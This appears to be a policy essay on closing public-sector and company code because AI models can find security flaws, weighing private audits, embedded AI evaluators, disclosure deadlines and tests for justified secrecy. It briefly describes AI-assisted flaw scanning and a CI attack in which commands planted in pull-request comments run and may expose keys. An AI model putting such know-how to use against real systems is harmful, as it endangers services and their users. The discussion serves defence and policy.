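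Some of the missing repositories may have been retired, but retiring a project doesn't require hiding it. *Retire a repo*, the instructions used by the team behind the GOV.UK website, tells staff to add a note saying that the project has been retired and what has replaced it, and then to archive the repository, which stops further changes but leaves the code readable. NHS England doesn't have to follow these instructions, but they show that a public body can retire old code openly.

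Reorganisation is another possible cause. *Statistical publications consultation* (NHS England, 2026), dated 9 September, proposes cutting some of NHS England's more than 200 sets of reports as the organisation shrinks and moves into the Department of Health and Social Care. Staff might have removed the code for reports they expected to drop. No direct evidence supports this, and the cuts were still proposals when the repositories began to disappear.

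The timing is odd if security was the reason. NHS England had told staff repositories would become private on 11 May, yet nearly 13 a week were still disappearing in the autumn. If these were late closures under the same policy, the code had stayed public for four months after a deadline that NHS England treated as urgent, while AI models kept improving.

Näder's article quotes no reply from NHS England. In May its spokesperson had told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary, which doesn't explain removals that began in September. NHS England could explain them by publishing a list of the repositories with a reason for each.

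### Who used the code

According to Näder, the missing repositories include code and documentation for primary care, vaccinations and screening, as well as standards for exchanging records between systems. They also include programs that produce health statistics.

Those programs matter because a statistic depends on choices that its readers can't see. Suppose that 1,000 patients request appointments, 100 of them cancel, and 810 are seen within two weeks. A program that ignores the cancellations calculates that the service met its target for 90% of patients, while one that counts them calculates 81%. Anyone who can read the program can find out which method it uses. People without access to it have to rely on the written description, which may be incomplete or out of date.

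Outsiders had trouble getting such code even before Mythos, so the closure widened an existing gap in access. In March 2024 a member of the House of Lords asked for the code behind two NHS England dashboards, one on ambulances and one on Covid. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2024) records the government's answer that NHS England would "from time to time" publish examples it considered useful.

Other programmers reused NHS code in their own projects. One commented under Eden's post that an NHS module for running websites on Amazon's cloud had been "quite helpful", partly because it showed how a large organisation does this. The module is among the ten most-bookmarked NHS repositories on GitHub, according to the inventory.

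Such users may lose little if somebody has kept a copy. Simon Willison went looking for a database tool published by the Department for Business and Trade and found that its repository was gone. *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org* describes how he recovered the code from Software Heritage, a public archive, and republished it, as the licence allowed. He already knew the tool's name and where to look, whereas someone who had never heard of it would probably have written a new one. Any later fixes the department makes won't reach Willison's copy.

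Companies that connect their software to NHS systems may be hit harder. When a patient moves to a new doctor, the old practice's software has to send the record in a form the new practice's software can read. NHS repositories contain specifications for such connections and some programs that make them. A large supplier can ask NHS England for access to a private repository, but a small developer may not know the repository exists. Hiding a specification is also unlikely to protect it, because every supplier needs a copy.

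### Who finds the flaws

Chris Nesbitt-Smith's scan of 349 government codebases is the best evidence that outsiders find real flaws in public-sector code. Lojo's figure of more than 100 serious flaws is about one for every three or four codebases. At that rate, the 152 missing repositories would contain about 44 serious flaws that outsiders could no longer find by reading the code. The true number is probably lower, since many NHS repositories hold only documentation or simple tools. Closing the repositories also makes the same flaws harder for attackers to find.

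There is less evidence that outsiders were searching NHS code before AI made it easy. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NHSDigital issue stats* counts only 214 issues (bug reports and change requests) for one of the main NHS GitHub accounts up to February 2026, 139 of them in just six repositories. The figures don't separate outsiders from staff, and people usually report security flaws privately. But the low count suggests that most of the repositories attracted little attention.

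Government staff have since used AI models to scan their own public code, at hackathons described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Staff from nine organisations made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, before a person checked the result. The most serious findings included flaws that would let an attacker get past a login or run their own commands.

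Some of the 407 flaws were already known, and other protections made some of them harmless. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Although the code was public, outsiders had evidently not reported the flaws that were new to the departments, and attackers had apparently not used them. For these flaws, publishing the code had helped less than supporters of openness expect, but it had also done less harm than supporters of closure fear. Low-cost AI scanning could change how often outsiders report such flaws and how often attackers exploit them.

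One finding supports closure for a reason the usual arguments miss. A repository for an important government service had an automated process that ran whenever someone commented on a proposed code change. A stranger could put commands in a comment and the process would run them, which might expose the passwords and keys it used. Closing the repository would have blocked this attack by strangers, because they can't comment on a private repository. But the programmers could also block it by changing the process so that strangers' comments no longer trigger it, which would let them keep the code public.

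Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws outsiders find in public-sector code compared with staff who search just as hard. The wider research is also thin. DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* describes a University of Greenwich review that screened 14,561 academic records and found only 43 that met its criteria.

### What outsiders can check at an AI company

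When an AI developer withholds a model or a finding, outsiders can't repeat its tests, and a published hash is no evidence that a finding is right. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started letting some outside researchers work as *embedded evaluators*, who examine a company's models from inside the company.

Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October and compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

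| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Each organisation, independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

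Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

The terms are a real improvement on trusting a company's account of itself. An evaluator who can read internal records may notice that a company ran ten tests and reported only the best, which no outsider could learn from the published result. The right to publish matters as much, because without it a company could suppress an unwelcome report.

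The redactions are harder to judge from outside. "Confidential information" could cover a great deal at a company whose main assets are its methods. Even a narrow redaction can remove the detail a particular reader needs, such as the name of a cipher a model has broken.

METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. It is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. But METR can tell the public more, because bank examiners normally keep their reports confidential.

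Neither arrangement was designed for the cryptographic findings that the two companies acknowledged in December. An organisation that is good at testing how AI models behave may not have anyone who can judge an attack on elliptic curves, unlike the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers.

Letting in a few evaluators also doesn't oblige a company to tell everyone else more. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which academic researchers publish, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing and how people use their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview cannot explain it, because the announcement came four months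 after the 2025 edition appeared in December. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons for saying little about their training data.

### What private audit can replace

A defender of closure can argue that none of this requires public code. An institution can search its own systems, hire experts and give them information that no member of the public should have, such as server settings and security logs. The hackathons suggest that this works, since government staff found serious flaws that years of public access had not revealed. An embedded evaluator can also test a dangerous model before its release, when the public cannot inspect it.

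This argument is strong for finding flaws, provided the institution pays for the audits and acts on the results. But the hackathons were quick and cheap partly because the code was public. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre explained that departments had checked the code for sensitive material before publishing it, so they could send it to AI companies with little further review. A department that wants to scan closed code has to do that review first. The Centre plans to extend the work to closed code, which should show how much more those scans cost.

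Private audits also leave the public with little to check. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported the total number of flaws found in the government's later AI trial, which covered 18 departments. A patient can't tell from that total whether any of the flaws were in the service that holds their records, or whether anyone has fixed them.

An auditor also looks for what the institution asks about. Someone hired to find security flaws has no reason to question whether a waiting-time statistic should include cancelled appointments, since a secure program can still produce a misleading number. A critic of the NHS might ask that question unprompted, but only if the code is public. An audit also doesn't let another hospital reuse the software.

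Finally, a private repository may be visible to more people than its owner thinks. Eden (2025), in *Responsible disclosure joiners movers and leavers in NHS BSA*, described being able to see all of one NHS body's private repositories on GitHub, and even create new ones, because it had left many old accounts on its list of users. The repositories contained no patient data, and Eden reported the problem. An audit of the code alone would have missed it, because the mistake was in how the organisation managed its accounts.

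### Whether temporary closures end

FSFE made its count 28 weeks after NHS England's deadline. In the earlier invented example, closure cost £25,000 a week and an assessment took eight weeks. At that rate, 28 weeks of closure would have cost £700,000, including £500,000 after the assessment should have finished.

Like NHS England, Cal.com said it hoped to reopen its code but gave no date or condition for doing so. Critics of NHS England can hold it to its own service standard, which still requires new code to be "open and reusable". Cal.com has no such rule, though its customers could put pressure on it by leaving. If they stay, it has little commercial reason to publish code that a competitor could copy.

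Code written in private can be published later. The housing ministry's system for Homes for Ukraine data was about a year old when Stevens announced that the team had published its code. The team wanted to publish it, though Stevens admitted that working in the open can be "daunting" because everyone can see a programmer's mistakes. But this was only one system, and an institution that has closed hundreds of repositories may no longer have a team for each.

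Reopening a repository also takes more work the longer it stays closed. Suppose a programmer on the booking service pastes a database password into a private file in June and deletes it in July. The password is no longer in the current version, but anyone who can read the history can still find it. Before reopening the repository, the hospital therefore has to search every change made since the closure and replace any password or key it finds. It could instead publish only the current version, but outside reviewers would then be unable to see when a flaw appeared or which change fixed it.

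At two days per repository, checking 430 repositories would take one person about four years. AI tools could do much of the searching, but somebody would still have to review the results. The task would be much smaller if programmers had kept writing code as though it were public, and an institution could require this from the first day of a closure.

Outside users won't necessarily come back when the code reopens. If they have maintained their own copy of an NHS module, a year of separate changes may have made it incompatible with the original. NHS England may then have lost the people who used to report bugs.

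NHS England may be abolished before it ends the current closure. Collis (2026) wrote in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control* that a bill due back in the House of Lords in October would abolish the organisation. When NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in 2025, it told Digital Health News that the policies had ceased to exist in 2021, when NHSX merged into other NHS bodies. The promise that the current closure is temporary could lapse in the same way if NHS England is abolished.

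Eden wanted the Department of Health and Social Care to bring NHS England back into line, or the Government Digital Service to reassert its power to veto technical decisions. The department will soon be responsible for the private repositories itself if it takes over NHS England's work. Unless NHS England hands over a record of why it closed each one, the department's staff will have to work out for themselves which ones they can reopen.

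## Tests for telling justified caution from reflex

The Government Digital Service (GDS) asks public bodies to record their reasons for closing code. Software researchers, legislators and scientists have also written rules for deciding when secrecy is justified and when it should end. An outsider can combine these rules into tests for any closure.

### The British rule for exceptions

GDS lets a department close code if publishing it would create "a specific, credible route to harm". *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* requires a threat model covering the attacker, what publication adds and the path to harm. The exception must also be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. A shortage of programmers is not grounds for an exception.

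For the booking service, the hospital could hide only the part of the code that handles bookings, and reopen it when the patch is running or after six weeks, whichever comes first. If the patch is late, the manager has to ask for more time and explain the delay.

GDS set no maximum length for an exception and didn't say who should approve one. A department could therefore grant itself a five-year exception, and the manager who wanted the closure could also be the person who renews it.

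### Disclosure deadlines and fingerprints

Researchers who find flaws in other people's software face a similar problem, because a company has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if it knows the flaw will stay secret. Coordinated disclosure addresses this by setting a deadline, such as the 135-day limit that Carlini and colleagues accepted for the flaws Mythos Preview found. The company has time to write a patch, but it can't extend the secrecy by doing nothing.

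Some laws set much shorter deadlines for telling the authorities. OpenSSF describes an EU rule, in force since 11 September 2026, for companies that sell digital products. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Officials can then start helping while the details stay confidential.

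A finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of its report at the start, as Carlini and colleagues did, to prove later what it knew then. This works because changing even one comma in the report produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

A short or predictable document needs extra protection. If a company published the fingerprint of the sentence "We can break RSA", anyone could compute the fingerprints of a few hundred similar sentences and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document and revealing the number only when it releases the text.

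A fingerprint doesn't show that a finding is correct. The finder could also mislead people by publishing fingerprints of ten contradictory claims and later revealing only the one that turned out to be true. A promise to release every document by a fixed date, like the one Carlini and colleagues made, prevents this.

Anthropic and OpenAI included no fingerprints in their joint statement on the cryptographic findings, and said they would not publish their "exact discovery timelines". Fingerprints would have let them prove a few years from now what they knew by 5 December 2026, without helping an attacker now.

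### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks.

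A developer may remove information from these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, it might explain that it removed two paragraphs about a browser flaw because the browser has no patch yet. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the paragraphs would still exist if an investigator doubted that explanation during that time.

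The rule has weaknesses. "Trade secrets" can cover a great deal, and a developer may argue that even describing a redaction would be dangerous. The law also sets no date for restoring the missing text, so details of a browser flaw can stay redacted after the flaw is fixed.

SB 53 probably applied to the limited release of Mythos Preview, because giving a model to outside organisations for their own use counts as deploying it. The law probably did not require a public account of the December findings, which came from tests of unreleased models. Large developers do have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential. AGORA's text also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people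 or causes over $1 billion in damage. Using a secret method to spy on other people's messages would probably fall outside that definition.

### Limits on research secrecy in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using published American research to build weapons. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but the panel found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a serious loss. Most of the damage came through other routes, such as spying and legal purchases of equipment.

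The Corson panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly and can move quickly from basic science to use.
- It has a direct military use, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
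- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

If a project met all four but didn't justify formal classification, the panel would let the funding agency see a paper when the researchers submitted it to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The government would also have to regularly count the restrictions it imposed.

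President Reagan issued a simpler rule in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covered federally funded basic and applied research that scientists would ordinarily publish. Agencies that wanted to keep such research secret had to classify it, and were supposed to decide whether to before awarding the grant. This makes secrecy a formal decision that someone has to take responsibility for. However, the directive allowed other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article on the directive, called this exception a loophole through which the administration could still exert control.

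These rules don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, which aren't universities and, as far as anyone has said, aren't doing this work on federal grants. But the fourth condition helps in judging the NSA's request that AI companies pause some cryptography research. The National Academies found that much of the technology the Soviet Union obtained had done little harm, in some cases because other countries had it too. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes a modern version of this objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

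By 1982 the NSA had a voluntary arrangement for reviewing cryptography papers and negotiating changes before publication. In December 2026 it was considering a "first look" at AI companies' findings, which would extend the idea from papers to discoveries that may never be published.

### Eight tests

The rules above, together with the evidence on copies and on attacks without source code, suggest eight tests. An institution can satisfy any of them in form but not in substance, so the table's last column gives an example of this to watch for.

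| Test | Why it matters | How to pass in form only |
|---|---|---|
| A stated path to harm | Others can dispute a specific claim, and everyone can see which repair would end the danger | Write "attackers may use AI to find flaws" for every repository |
| A real gain over what attackers still have | Hiding code achieves little if attackers can learn the same thing from the running service | Cite a test on a different kind of software |
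| Material that can still be hidden | Old copies remain available after a closure | Look for copies on GitHub and ignore other archives |
| Narrow scope | Every extra repository costs its users something | Close only "sensitive" code, then call everything sensitive |
| An end date | A closure otherwise lasts until somebody takes the trouble to reverse it | Renew it every year without looking at the code |
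| Repair under way | Secrecy delays an attacker but leaves the flaw in place | Add the flaw to a list and assign nobody to fix it |
| An outsider who sees what is hidden | Someone independent can catch mistakes without telling attackers | Hire a consultant who may not publish and wants more work |
| Published reasons | Users can plan, and critics can respond to the real argument | Publish a paragraph that would fit any closure |

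A quick way to detect an empty threat model is to replace the repository's name with another one. If a threat model written for a booking service makes just as much sense for a collection of clinic leaflets, its writer hasn't identified a path to harm.

The most important test is whether closing the code protects anyone. If attackers gain nothing from the code or already have it, closing it protects nobody, even if the institution sets an end date and publishes a careful explanation. A closure that does protect people but lacks an end date is easier to correct, because the institution can add one without revealing anything.

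Even if a closure passes all eight tests, the hospital still has to judge whether the closure prevents enough harm to justify the work it disrupts. The tests show whether anyone has the information to make that judgment.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to what the public knew by early December 2026. "Unknown" means the institution may have done what the test requires but outsiders can't tell.

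| Test | NHS England's code | Cal.com's code | Cryptographic findings | Mythos Preview's limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | None published; private threat model unknown | Yes, but general | In outline; method and algorithms withheld | Yes, with test results |
| Gain over what attackers have | Unknown; varies by repository | Unknown; probably largest for server code | Probably large, unless a rival has the same attack | Large in April, much smaller by December |
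| Can still be hidden | New code yes, old code mostly no | Rewritten parts probably yes, old code no | Yes, until someone else finds it | Yes, but rivals can build similar models |
| Narrow scope | No | Partly; a limited version stays open | Mostly for the findings, not for the research pause | Yes; one model, with access for selected defenders |
| End date | None | None | None | None for the model; 135 days for reports of flaws |
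| Repair under way | Unknown | Unknown; some flaws unpatched in April | Yes, but slow in many organisations | Yes, through Project Glasswing |
| Outsider who sees it | Unknown | Unknown | Governments yes; independent cryptographers unknown | Yes; the AI Security Institute and partner organisations |
| Published reasons | A brief statement; the fuller note leaked | Yes | Partly, after days of confusion | Yes, in detail |

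NHS England has the most unknowns, which should be treated differently from its failures. A decision is bad if the facts available at the time didn't support it, but only unexplained if outsiders haven't seen those facts. SDLC-8 itself shows that the closure is broad and has no end date, so both count against the decision whatever else NHS England knew. NHS England may have a threat model that it kept private.

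Suppose NHS England's files show serious unpatched flaws in 12 repositories. Then closing those 12 was a good decision that NHS England failed to explain, but closing several hundred others would still need a separate reason. If the files contain only a general briefing about AI, the whole closure was reflexive, even if it happened to stop an attack.

Cal.com explained its decision better, but a company can explain a poor decision clearly. It hasn't published how much of the private code was never public or whether it has fixed the flaws that Strix reported. Its customers could learn more from those two facts than from its explanation.

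The limited release of Mythos Preview is the easiest to defend, at least as it stood in April. Anthropic described the danger, let a government body test the model, and gave access to people who could repair the software at risk. But other developers' models soon matched Mythos Preview's test results, so the restriction protected less each month. Even a limited release that was justified at first needs regular checks on what attackers can get elsewhere.

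### The problem of a secret overseer

The cryptographic findings pass most of the tests that concern protection, but they also show why it matters who the outsider is. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses to the US government, which is better than keeping them inside the companies. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have its own use for an unpublished attack, which would make it a poor judge of when the secrecy should end.

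In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. He writes that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This would help explain how a threat could be significant for a government without being immediate for the public. But the companies didn't mention computing power in their own statement, and VandeHei didn't name his sources.

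He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the government's approach to encryption was smart. The official arrangement, a voluntary vetting scheme that President Trump set up in June, is milder. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify for the scheme.

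If VandeHei is right, an outsider sees what the companies hide, but the public can't see how that outsider makes decisions. The Corson panel's idea of counting restrictions would help. The government could publish how many models it had asked developers to delay and how many findings it had asked them to withhold, without describing any of them. If a count jumped from two to 40, Congress would have reason to ask questions.

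Saying too little can also do harm. CyberScoop reports that, lacking information, people made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks and large parts of the internet might be vulnerable within days or weeks. The agencies could have said on 2 December that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, but they left the companies to announce this three days later. Saying so earlier would have been useful because organisations were being urged to adopt those standards, and Anthropic's unrelated papers had just raised doubts about the mathematics behind some of them.

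### When explaining a closure helps attackers

One objection to these tests is that a published threat model shows attackers where to look. This is a real danger if the hospital writes that its booking service doesn't check who owns a booking. Hiding only a few repositories can also show attackers where to look, even if the hospital doesn't explain why. If it hides one repository out of 400, an attacker with an old copy knows which one to study.

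This is a reason to hide slightly more than the flawed code. If the hospital hides ten similar repositories, the attacker has up to ten times as much to search. Also hiding 300 sets of leaflets and clinic tools would add very little, because the attacker would ignore them.

The hospital can also publish less detail at first. It could say that criminals might use the code to reach patients' records, that it has hidden ten repositories, and that it expects to finish repairs by 30 June. It could show the full threat model to GDS and publish only a fingerprint of it, made with the random number that prevents guessing. Once the patch is running, the hospital would release the text. If the fingerprint matches, outsiders know that the hospital didn't invent this reason after people complained.

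### When there is no time to explain

A better objection is that emergencies leave no time to write a threat model first. If a programmer finds a working password for patients' records in a public repository, the institution should hide the repository and replace the password immediately. But someone can still write the threat model within days. An institution could let any manager close code at once, then require the code to be reopened after a week if nobody has written the threat model.

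NHS England had more time than that, because it scheduled the closures for 12 days after sending out SDLC-8. Staff could easily have written a page about the most worrying services in that time, but they would have struggled to cover everything. If about 430 repositories were affected, as the autumn count suggests, spending an hour on each would have taken one person more than 11 weeks. An emergency closure of the whole collection is easier to defend if staff then sort through it quickly, starting by reopening the leaflets and other code that obviously can't harm anyone.

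### Closing for a fixed period

Under SDLC-8, a repository went private unless its team won an exemption. An institution could likewise make the code public again automatically after, say, eight weeks, unless a named manager applied to keep it closed and gave a current reason.

The danger is that somebody forgets to renew a closure that is still needed. In the earlier invented example, closure cost £25,000 a week, while leaving dangerous code public cost an expected £500,000 a week. Mistakenly reopening dangerous code therefore costs a net £475,000 a week, 19 times as much as mistakenly keeping harmless code closed.

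But people are likely to notice the two mistakes at different speeds. Staff repairing a dangerous service have a strong reason to watch the date, and might correct the mistake within a week. A harmless tool might stay private for 20 weeks before anyone notices, which would cost £500,000. With these figures the two mistakes cost about the same, so automatic reopening is better if most forgotten closures involve harmless code. It is worse if programmers are so overstretched that dangerous code could stay public for weeks.

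The institution can reduce the risk by reopening only the version that was public before the closure. People may already have copies of that version, and it contains no passwords or comments that programmers added while the code was private. Staff would still have to check newer changes before publishing them.

Publishing the cryptographic findings automatically would be a mistake, because nobody can make a published attack secret again. An automatic review would be safer. The companies could agree to have independent cryptographers examine the findings every six months and publish a short statement on whether secrecy still protects anyone.

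### Who can enforce the tests

GDS had written most of these tests into guidance by 14 May, but NHS England's repositories were still disappearing in the autumn. The guidance is advisory and doesn't mention NHS England. OpenSSF's guest authors noted that NHS England's existing open-source policies "did not hold" once managers received an alarming briefing, and concluded that such policies need regular maintenance as well as enforcement.

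The Corson panel's recommendations met a similar problem. The foreword to the panel's National Academies report warned that turning good principles into government practice was "by no means assured". According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, Academy staff later said that officials were stretching their authority to impose secrecy, and some agencies were demanding to review research unrelated to national security.

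The binding laws that exist mostly cover other things. The EU's reporting deadlines apply to companies that sell digital products, so most public-sector code falls outside them. A British bill that was before the House of Lords in September would set similar deadlines for operators of essential services. Neither would require a hospital to explain why it had closed its code. SB 53 has financial penalties and requires reasons for secrecy, but only from AI developers and only for certain documents.

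A law can also produce paperwork without much security. The abandoned US rule on secure software relied on suppliers signing a form about their own practices. After that experience, OpenSSF recommended basing enforcement on observable, machine-readable evidence.

This approach suits closed code because a program can check every day whether a repository is public. Jonty's list of missing government code already does much of this without official help. GDS could ask each department for a register of closures that gives the start date, end date and responsible official for each, with code numbers in place of any names that would help an attacker. A program could then list every closure past its end date, which would reveal forgotten closures but wouldn't show whether the reasons for them were good.

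The health department or GDS would still need the power to act on the list. No public body has similar power over Cal.com, but its larger customers could negotiate contracts that let an independent expert inspect the private code each year and report back. A hospital that buys scheduling software could insist on this.
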